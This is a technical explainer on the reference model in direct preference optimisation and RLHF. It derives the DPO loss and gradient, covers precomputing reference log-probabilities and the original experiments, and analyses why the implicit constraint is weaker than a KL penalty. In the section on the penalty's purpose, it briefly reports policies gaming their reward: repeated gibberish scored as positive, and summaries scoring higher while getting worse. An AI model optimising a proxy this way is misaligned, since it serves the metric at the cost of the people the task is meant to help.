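# The reference model in direct preference optimisation, and what happens when training runs in stages

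## What preference training does and why it keeps a reference model

Preference training changes a language model's behaviour using comparisons between answers. Each comparison has a prompt, two answers, and a judgement from a person or another model of which answer is better. Training makes answers like the better ones more probable and answers like the worse ones less probable. Most methods keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model, and penalise the model in training for moving away from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. DPO builds the reference model into its loss function. Developers often run several preference stages in a row, so they have to choose a reference model for each stage. The reference model came into use with an older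 method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reasons for having one are easiest to see.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI work whose recipe later RLHF papers followed, define their model in this way. The product shrinks very fast, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

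log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 has probability 0.08 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.22 = −2.53. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139, which is not unusual for a good answer of that length.

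Papers on preference training call the model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π_θ, where θ stands for the model's weights. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and these probabilities sum to one. If training makes one answer more likely, it must therefore make some others less likely, including answers that are not in the training data.

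### From imitation to comparison

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not reliably answer requests. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers by raising their log-probability. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Training on comparisons between answers addresses both problems, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

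Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT, the best-known early example of the whole sequence, from GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for learning from rankings of answers, and then 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Current recipes often add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

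The basic unit of the data is the preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The labels are noisy. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and their trained labellers agreed with them on about 77%. A model of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

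P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the two rewards gives even odds. With a gap of 1, the better answer wins 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so preference data can never determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt.

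RLHF fits a separate network, the reward model, to these pairs. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores higher by 1, and 1.31 when it scores lower by 1. The trained model can predict labellers' choices fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles. Labellers agreed with each other on 66.9% of those comparisons.

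### Measuring distance from the reference

The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π_θ

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

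The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them in this example gives 0.511. RLHF puts the policy first, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reverse KL to the reference. This order imposes a large penalty when the policy puts substantial probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference, but only a small one when the policy drops answers. If the policy drops B altogether, the divergence rises only to log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference, the divergence is infinite. With the order reversed, dropping B would make the divergence infinite.

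### The penalised objective

RLHF trains the policy to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The reference is usually the SFT model, which is usually also the starting checkpoint, so the penalty begins at zero. The coefficient β sets the price of movement, in units of reward per nat. To continue the example, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0:

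| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best policy gives A a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues already state the general form of this optimum. It is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the reference probability of each answer multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

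In practice nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the training program samples some from the policy and scores each one as r(x, y) − β · log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, like the log-probabilities it comes from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward arrives at the end of the answer and the penalty applies at each token. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights.

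Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target, such as 10 nats for a task of writing cheerful text.

### Three reasons for the penalty

Rafailov and colleagues give the standard justification for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, preserves the variety of the policy's answers, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

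The argument from accuracy has the most vivid evidence. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one run they left out the penalty, and the model continued every passage with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The classifier had been trained on product reviews, so there was no reason to expect sensible scores for gibberish. Stiennon and colleagues found a subtler form of the same problem when they trained a range of summarisation policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human approval fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually summaries with higher predicted scores were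 worse. This loss of real quality while the training objective keeps improving is usually called overoptimisation.

The protection has limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not cure heavy-tailed reward errors, where huge overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the policy moves 1% of its probability onto an answer that the reference would give once in a billion tries, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer at 1,000. The expected reward rises by 10, while the KL divergence rises by only about 0.15 nats. A policy can also stay near the reference while being trained towards bad aims. A bug at OpenAI once flipped the sign of the reward but preserved the pull towards natural language, and Ziegler and colleagues report that the model ended up writing fluent, sexually explicit text from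 innocuous openings.

The argument from variety rests on an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its answers are) plus the average log-probability that the reference gives to those answers. The penalty therefore favours both randomness and text to which the reference gives high probability. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus alone, the output was still gibberish, only less repetitive. The optimal policy preserves variety in a precise sense, because two answers with equal reward keep the same relative odds that they had under the reference.

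More recent experiments on reasoning tasks support this, with conditions. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports that entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps without the penalty, while a very small penalty early in training prevented the collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy, and that it can hold back learning when the base model is weak. In tests on a small model with a penalty of β = 0.3, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.93 on a task where the initial model already scored 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, however, the same setting left diversity at 0.10 and cut the success rate to 21%,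 against 82% for a rival method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training. A penalty can only preserve variety that the reference has, and it preserves the reference's weaknesses too. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because long chains of reasoning naturally take a model far from where it began. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that argument but keeps the penalty because it made long training runs more stable.

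Collapse would be a problem even with a flawless reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if expected reward is the only goal, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or splits it among the answers that tie. For example, a model trained only to maximise a perfect judge's scores for poems would write the same poem every time, unless several tied for the top score. With the KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer that has nonzero probability under the reference model.

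That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since B keeps a probability of only about 0.00005 in the two-answer example at β = 0.1. The penalty for collapsing onto a single answer is minus that answer's log-probability under the reference, so it is small if the answer was already common. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) argues more generally that a policy can satisfy the penalised objective while concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the optimum shrinks to the highest-reward answers the reference could produce. How much variety survives depends on the size of β relative to the gaps between rewards.

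Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference as a prior, the state of belief before any feedback, and the reward as evidence. The optimum is then the Bayesian posterior. On this view, the reference and the reward together define the target of training, so changing the reference changes the target even if the rewards and β stay the same.

### What DPO set out to avoid

The older method needs a lot of computation to pursue that target. The policy has to generate fresh answers throughout training, and because text consists of discrete tokens, the program cannot differentiate the objective through the sampling step. Stiennon and colleagues needed a policy, a reward model and a value network (which predicts future reward) of equal size, besides the frozen reference, and the reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF,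 Lambert divides the work into collecting preference pairs, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the last two steps could be combined, so that training would reach the same optimum directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

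## The sigmoid DPO loss and what the reference model contributes to it

DPO uses a change of variables to express the reward in terms of the policy and the reference model. The formula for the best policy under the penalised objective can be solved for the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting the result into the loss that normally fits a reward model gives a loss on the policy itself. In this loss, the reference model contributes one fixed number per preference pair.

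### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, over the policy's own answers, of

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

Since r(x, y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β), both terms fit into the logarithm of a single ratio, with π(y | x) on top and π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) underneath. The average would be a KL divergence if the bottom of the ratio were a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), fixes this:

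Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The sum Z(x), called the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward but not on the policy, so training can only change the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

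In the earlier example with answers A and B, Z is 0.5 · e + 0.5 = 1.86 at β = 1, so A's probability is 1.36/1.86 = 0.73. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

Their next step is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

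r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

In the example, this returns 0.38 + 0.62 = 1 for A and −0.62 + 0.62 = 0 for B, as it should. The troublesome Z is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β · log[π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

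This formula gives the probability of a human preference in terms of the best policy and the reference alone. Nobody knows π*, so the last step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in its place and looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The loss on one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β · log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The program needs only four log-probabilities per pair, which it gets by running the two models over text that already exists. It can differentiate the result directly.

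### The implicit reward

This loss has the same form as the one used to fit a reward model in RLHF, but the implicit reward, β · log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], replaces the reward network's score. The implicit reward is positive when training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that DPO trains a policy and a reward model at once, with the same weights, though readers often think it trains only a policy.

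A reward network can output any number for any answer, while implicit rewards have to come from two probability distributions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can still represent the same preferences and lead to the same best policies, as long as the reference gives every answer a nonzero probability. They group reward functions into families whose members differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. All members of a family predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. Each family contains exactly one implicit reward, and subtracting β · log Z(x) from any other member produces it. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry.

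In the two-answer example, the original rewards were 1 for A and 0 for B, and the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The gap is still 1, but both rewards have fallen by 0.62. The size of this shift differs between prompts, so implicit rewards can rank answers to the same prompt but are risky to compare across prompts. The same policy also has different implicit rewards when measured against a different reference model, which matters once a later stage of training replaces the reference.

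### The margin form

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the four log-probabilities can be regrouped by model. Let Δ_θ be the policy's margin, log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x), and let Δ_ref be the same difference under the reference. Then

L_DPO = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))

To compute the loss, the code in the appendix of the DPO paper first takes each model's margin, then subtracts the reference's margin from the policy's. The reference gives each answer a log-probability, but only the difference between the two affects the loss. A reference that gives the answers −120 and −115 has the same effect as one that gives them −1,020 and −1,015.

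Subtracting the log-probabilities of the two answers under the best policy shows what this number does to the target of training:

Δ* = Δ_ref + [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]/β

The loss measures the policy's margin relative to the reference margin, and β determines how far a given reward gap should move it. If the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, the ideal margin is 1 nat above the reference margin at β = 1 and 10 nats above it at β = 0.1.

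In an example with β = 0.1, the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −115, so Δ_ref = −5 and the rejected answer is more probable. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the relative margin Δ_θ − Δ_ref is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Later the policy reaches −118 for the chosen answer and −123 for the rejected one. Its margin is now +5, the relative margin is 10, and the loss is −log σ(0.1 · 10) = 0.313. The implicit rewards are 0.1 · (−118 + 120) = 0.2 for the chosen answer and 0.1 · (−123 + 115) = −0.8 for the rejected one.

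Suppose instead that the reference had given the chosen answer −115 and the rejected answer −120, so that Δ_ref = +5. The same policy, with log-probabilities of −118 and −123, would have a relative margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. Both implicit rewards would be −0.3. The loss would show no improvement over the reference, because the reference already favoured the chosen answer by the same amount. The table sets out both cases, together with a reference margin of zero, which is equivalent to having no reference. The weight in the table controls how strongly the pair affects the policy's update.

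| Reference margin Δ_ref | Loss at Δ_θ = −5 | Weight at Δ_θ = −5 | Loss at Δ_θ = +5 | Weight at Δ_θ = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.974 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| +5 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

The subtraction also affects how people should read training logs. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, the software records the average implicit rewards, the gap between them, and an "accuracy", which is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. This accuracy measures movement away from the reference. In the first version of the worked pair, a policy with log-probabilities of −119 for the chosen answer and −115 for the rejected one counts as accurate because its margin has risen from −5 to −4, even though it still gives the rejected answer about 55 times the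 probability of the chosen one.

### The gradient and its weight

Write u for β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss on one pair:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

(Readers who check this against the appendix of the DPO paper will find the chosen and rejected answers swapped at the start of the calculation. Lambert works through it with the signs right.)

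The bracket is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The reference does not appear in the bracket because its log-probabilities are constants, so their derivative is zero. It appears only in the weight σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), a number between 0 and 1. For a given policy and pair, the choice of reference can therefore change the size of the update but not its direction.

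The weight is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred to the chosen one. It starts at 0.5, and in the worked pair it falls to 0.269 once the relative margin reaches 10 nats. At 50 nats it would be 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further influence. If training on other data pushes the relative margin below zero, the weight rises above 0.5 and the pair has more influence. The coefficient β determines how quickly the weight changes with the margin. At β = 0.5, the weight reaches 0.269 after only 2 nats. The β that multiplies the whole gradient matters less than it seems to, because optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, largely cancel any constant scaling of the gradients.

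A training step adds up the gradients from many pairs, so the reference does influence the overall direction. Consider two pairs on which the policy has the same margin of +5, with reference margins of −5 and +5. Their weights are 0.269 and 0.5, so the second pair counts for nearly twice as much as the first. Over the whole dataset, the reference gives more weight to pairs where its own margin is large and positive, and so determines which pairs dominate training.

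Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, call the reference a "data weight adjuster" for this reason. They point out that the policy and reference usually start from the same model, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5 and the reference does not initially distinguish between pairs. As training goes on, it increasingly reduces the weight of the pairs on which the policy has moved furthest. Pan and colleagues consider this a waste of the weighting and prefer a reference that differs from the starting checkpoint. Their algebra follows directly from the gradient, but only experiments can show whether uneven initial weights help.

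Rafailov and colleagues had a more basic reason to care about the weight. They compared DPO with a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l | x) with constant strength. When the two terms count equally, this amounts to the DPO gradient without the weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the model trained this way produced a few relevant words and then repeated "when" until the end of the answer. Because its output was generally meaningless, they left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments. They blamed the unconstrained lowering of probabilities, which fits the mathematics. A log-probability can fall without limit, so an objective that rewards the fall at a constant rate keeps lowering it, even on pairs the policy already separates well.

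This is good evidence that the weight matters, but it doesn't isolate the reference's contribution, because removing the weight removes both the reference and the sigmoid. With Δ_ref set to zero for every pair, the weight is σ(−βΔ_θ), which still shrinks as the margin grows. The reference changes the margin at which the weight begins to shrink on each pair.

### Computing the reference margin once

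During an ordinary DPO run neither the reference nor the pairs change, so Δ_ref is a constant for each pair. A program can run the reference model over the dataset before training, store the results, and remove the model from memory. One number per pair is enough for the loss, but implementations usually store the two log-probabilities separately, which also lets them report an implicit reward for each answer.

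The main saving is in GPU memory. Lambert puts the reduction in peak memory at about 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates a saving of about 140 GB across a cluster for a 70-billion-parameter model, which matches two bytes per parameter, and suggests using the space to process more pairs at a time. The fraction saved will vary with the set-up, because a policy in training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen reference needs neither. Training with several passes over the data is also faster, because the reference processes each answer only once.

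*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training Llama 3.1 models, used this technique for its 70-billion-parameter DPO runs. It also ran the chosen and rejected answers through the policy separately instead of in one large batch. In a test, the two changes reduced memory use. Training losses were nearly identical to those of the standard implementation, as expected, because neither change alters the loss mathematically.

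A true KL penalty is much harder to prepare in advance. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which adds such a penalty to fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, has to store the reference's output for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a single answer of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 25.6 million numbers, where DPO needs one. The paper finds the extra storage worthwhile when the dataset is small and the model is large. In RLHF, the penalty can't be prepared in advance at all, because it applies to answers that the policy has yet to generate. DPO needs so little storage because it uses little information from the reference, which may or may not be enough to limit the KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as only implicit in the loss.

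Precomputed values are valid only for the reference model that produced them, so anyone who changes the reference between stages has to run the new one over the data again. Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was before DPO as the reference unless the user supplies another. It does not allow precomputed values to be used with the option that updates the reference during training, or with streaming datasets, which arrive piece by piece during training.

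### Where the pairs should come from

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates two answers to every prompt, people label the better one, and DPO then trains the policy against that same reference. Their derivation holds for any pair of answers to which the reference gives nonzero probability, whatever their source. The source still matters in practice because the loss only involves answers that appear in the data. If the reference generated them, the labels cover the kind of text that the policy produces at the start of training. If another model wrote them, the policy may learn to rank answers that it would almost never give.

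In practice, people wanted to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers came from somebody else's model. The DPO paper recommends using the SFT model that generated the answers as the reference when it is available, and otherwise fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen answers alone. This brings the reference closer to the unknown model behind the data, but only approximately, because the substitute learns from the better half of that model's answers. The substitute then serves as both reference and starting checkpoint. Any margin it gained from imitating the chosen answers becomes part of Δ_ref, and DPO measures progress from there.

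### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The tasks differ in how well they meet the assumption about the source of the data.

The first task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and here the assumption held exactly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, used that model to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier decided which continuation in each pair was better. Because the classifier was by definition the true reward, they could measure the reward each method achieved and its KL divergence from the reference. They made 22 training runs with different settings, including β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and KL targets from 3 to 12 nats for PPO, and evaluated the policies every 100 steps. DPO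 had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, which avoided the errors of a learned reward model. Since both methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO optimised it less effectively, at least in these implementations.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with human preferences from earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues. The summaries in that dataset came from a different but similarly trained SFT model. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). At higher temperatures, PPO's results fell sharply, to the level of GPT-J without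 fine-tuning, while DPO's were much steadier. The researchers used β = 0.5 for this task instead of their default of 0.1, and did little to tune it.

A gap of four points depends heavily on the judge, so the researchers also ran a study with 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The margin of error is about six points either way, and probably more, since most comparisons had two raters whose judgments were not independent. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but 47% when they did not, which would have reversed the ranking. For their main results, the researchers used the instructions asking for concision because GPT-4's judgments then agreed better with people's overall. Pairs of raters agreed on 65% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, so the difference in quality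 was evidently hard to see.

Both models then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, and PPO won 26%. At a slightly higher temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. This was a first sign that DPO's advantage extended beyond the training distribution, even though PPO had also seen extra unlabelled Reddit posts during training.

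The third task, single-turn dialogue, needed the fallback. It used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 170,000 conversations, whose answers came from a large model that the researchers could not identify. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers to make a reference model, then ran DPO from it. As judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen answers in the test set. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and picking the one a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for normal use. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia-2.8B, so there was no proper comparison with PPO, and they treated the best of 128 as a rough stand-in.

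Some examples in their appendix show how noisy this evaluation was. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the dataset's preferred answer was 11. The DPO-trained model correctly answered nine but then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic, and GPT-4 chose 11 as the accurate answer.

Later work has been less favourable to DPO on quality but has confirmed that it needs less compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites several studies, some with the same data for both methods, in which reinforcement learning came out slightly ahead. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, PPO without much tuning scored slightly below DPO, and a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took 4 hours on one. Lambert, who wrote the textbook, now thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. He also recalls that researchers didn't find data and settings that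 made DPO work well until autumn 2023. The textbook singles out learning rates, which had to be surprisingly low.

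## Why the reference term is weaker than a KL penalty

A KL penalty depends on every answer the policy might give, but the DPO loss derived from it depends only on the margin between the two answers in each pair. The two objectives have the same solution if the implicit reward is right for every possible answer, which no realistic set of pairs can guarantee. Training can therefore fail in two ways: the margin on a pair can grow without limit, and the probabilities of both answers can fall by the same factor without changing the loss.

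### Margins without a limit

If the chosen answer in a pair wins every comparison, its win probability is 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap in reward. The loss −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) therefore has no minimum and keeps falling as the relative margin Δ_θ − Δ_ref grows, whatever the value of β.

Disagreement among labellers would stop the relative margin from growing. If labellers compare the same two answers many times and prefer one of them 75% of the time, the average loss is lowest when β times the relative margin equals log 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1, that is a relative margin of about 11 nats.

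| β × relative margin | Loss if the chosen answer always wins | Average loss if it wins 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.257 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.500 |

Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so most pairs look like certain wins, even those on which labellers would split three to one. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the final margin depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how much the pairs conflict, as well as on β.

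Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument that the separate reward model in RLHF itself regularises the policy, because it has to fit all the preferences with one learned function. DPO removes the reward model, so the policy may end up giving one answer with near certainty.

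### A shift that leaves the loss unchanged

The loss is also unaffected by any change in log-probability that the two answers in a pair share. If both log-probabilities fall by 3 nats, the margin stays the same, and so does the loss. This matters, for example, when a prompt has three possible answers and the data compare only two of them.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Relative margin | Loss, β = 0.1 | KL from reference (nats) |
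|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Near policy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.640 | 0.08 |
| Far policy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.640 | 0.74 |

Both policies make the chosen answer three times as probable as the rejected one, so their losses are equal at every β. But the far policy has cut the chosen answer's probability by a factor of ten and moved nine times as far from the reference as the other policy.

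The near and far policies are also each the exact optimum of the penalised objective for some reward function. At β = 1, the near policy is optimal if the third answer's reward is 0.4 below the chosen answer's, and the far policy is optimal if it is 3.2 above. The data are consistent with both reward functions. A set of comparisons between the third answer and either of the others would distinguish them. In general, determining a policy over K answers takes comparisons on at least K − 1 different pairs that together connect all the answers, and a language model has far more possible answers than any dataset has pairs.

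*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for DPO and similar losses. When labels conflict and some answers are missing from the data, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, and these policies can put probability on the missing answers. In the paper's simplest example, each of two answers beats the other once. If the reference gives the two equal probability, any policy that also does so is optimal, even if it gives almost all of its probability to a third answer.

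### How much data the equivalence needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express the missing condition as data coverage. They assume that the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) never exceeds some number C for any policy or answer. DPO then falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on answers drawn from the reference. A policy could put all its probability on an answer whose log-probability under the reference is −139, so C would have to be at least e¹³⁹, or about 10⁶⁰, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for real models.

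They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without coverage. We can illustrate their construction by adding a third answer, C, to the earlier example with answers A and B at β = 1. The reference gives C zero probability. Lowering the implicit rewards of A and B by 0.01 cuts their probabilities from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.724 and 0.266, and the remaining 1% goes to C. The implicit reward is still almost perfect on every answer the reference could produce, but the KL divergence is infinite.

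A language model gives every answer some probability, so the real divergence would be finite. If C had a log-probability of −139 under the reference, it would add about 1.3 nats to the divergence. With a weaker anchor, β = 0.1, the same reward error moves almost 10% of the probability to C, which adds 13 nats.

RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because it measures the divergence on the policy's own answers. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, or 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The data then only have to cover policies within that bound. This advantage depends on keeping the scores bounded, which developers commonly do by clipping or normalising them. It is also limited, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some answers far more probable than the reference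 does.

More recent theory keeps the same kind of condition. For its main equivalence result for IPO, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that both the reference model and the distribution that supplies the comparisons give every answer nonzero probability.

### Likelihood displacement

Even if the loss permits a policy far from the reference, training may not lead to one, but it does often lower the probability of chosen answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

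Invariance to a common shift alone can't explain displacement. A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If every answer had its own independent logit, a gradient step on one pair would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen answer's probability would always rise. But a real model computes all the logits at a given position by taking the dot product of one hidden vector with a vector for each token. The update moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, which changes the logits of other tokens too.

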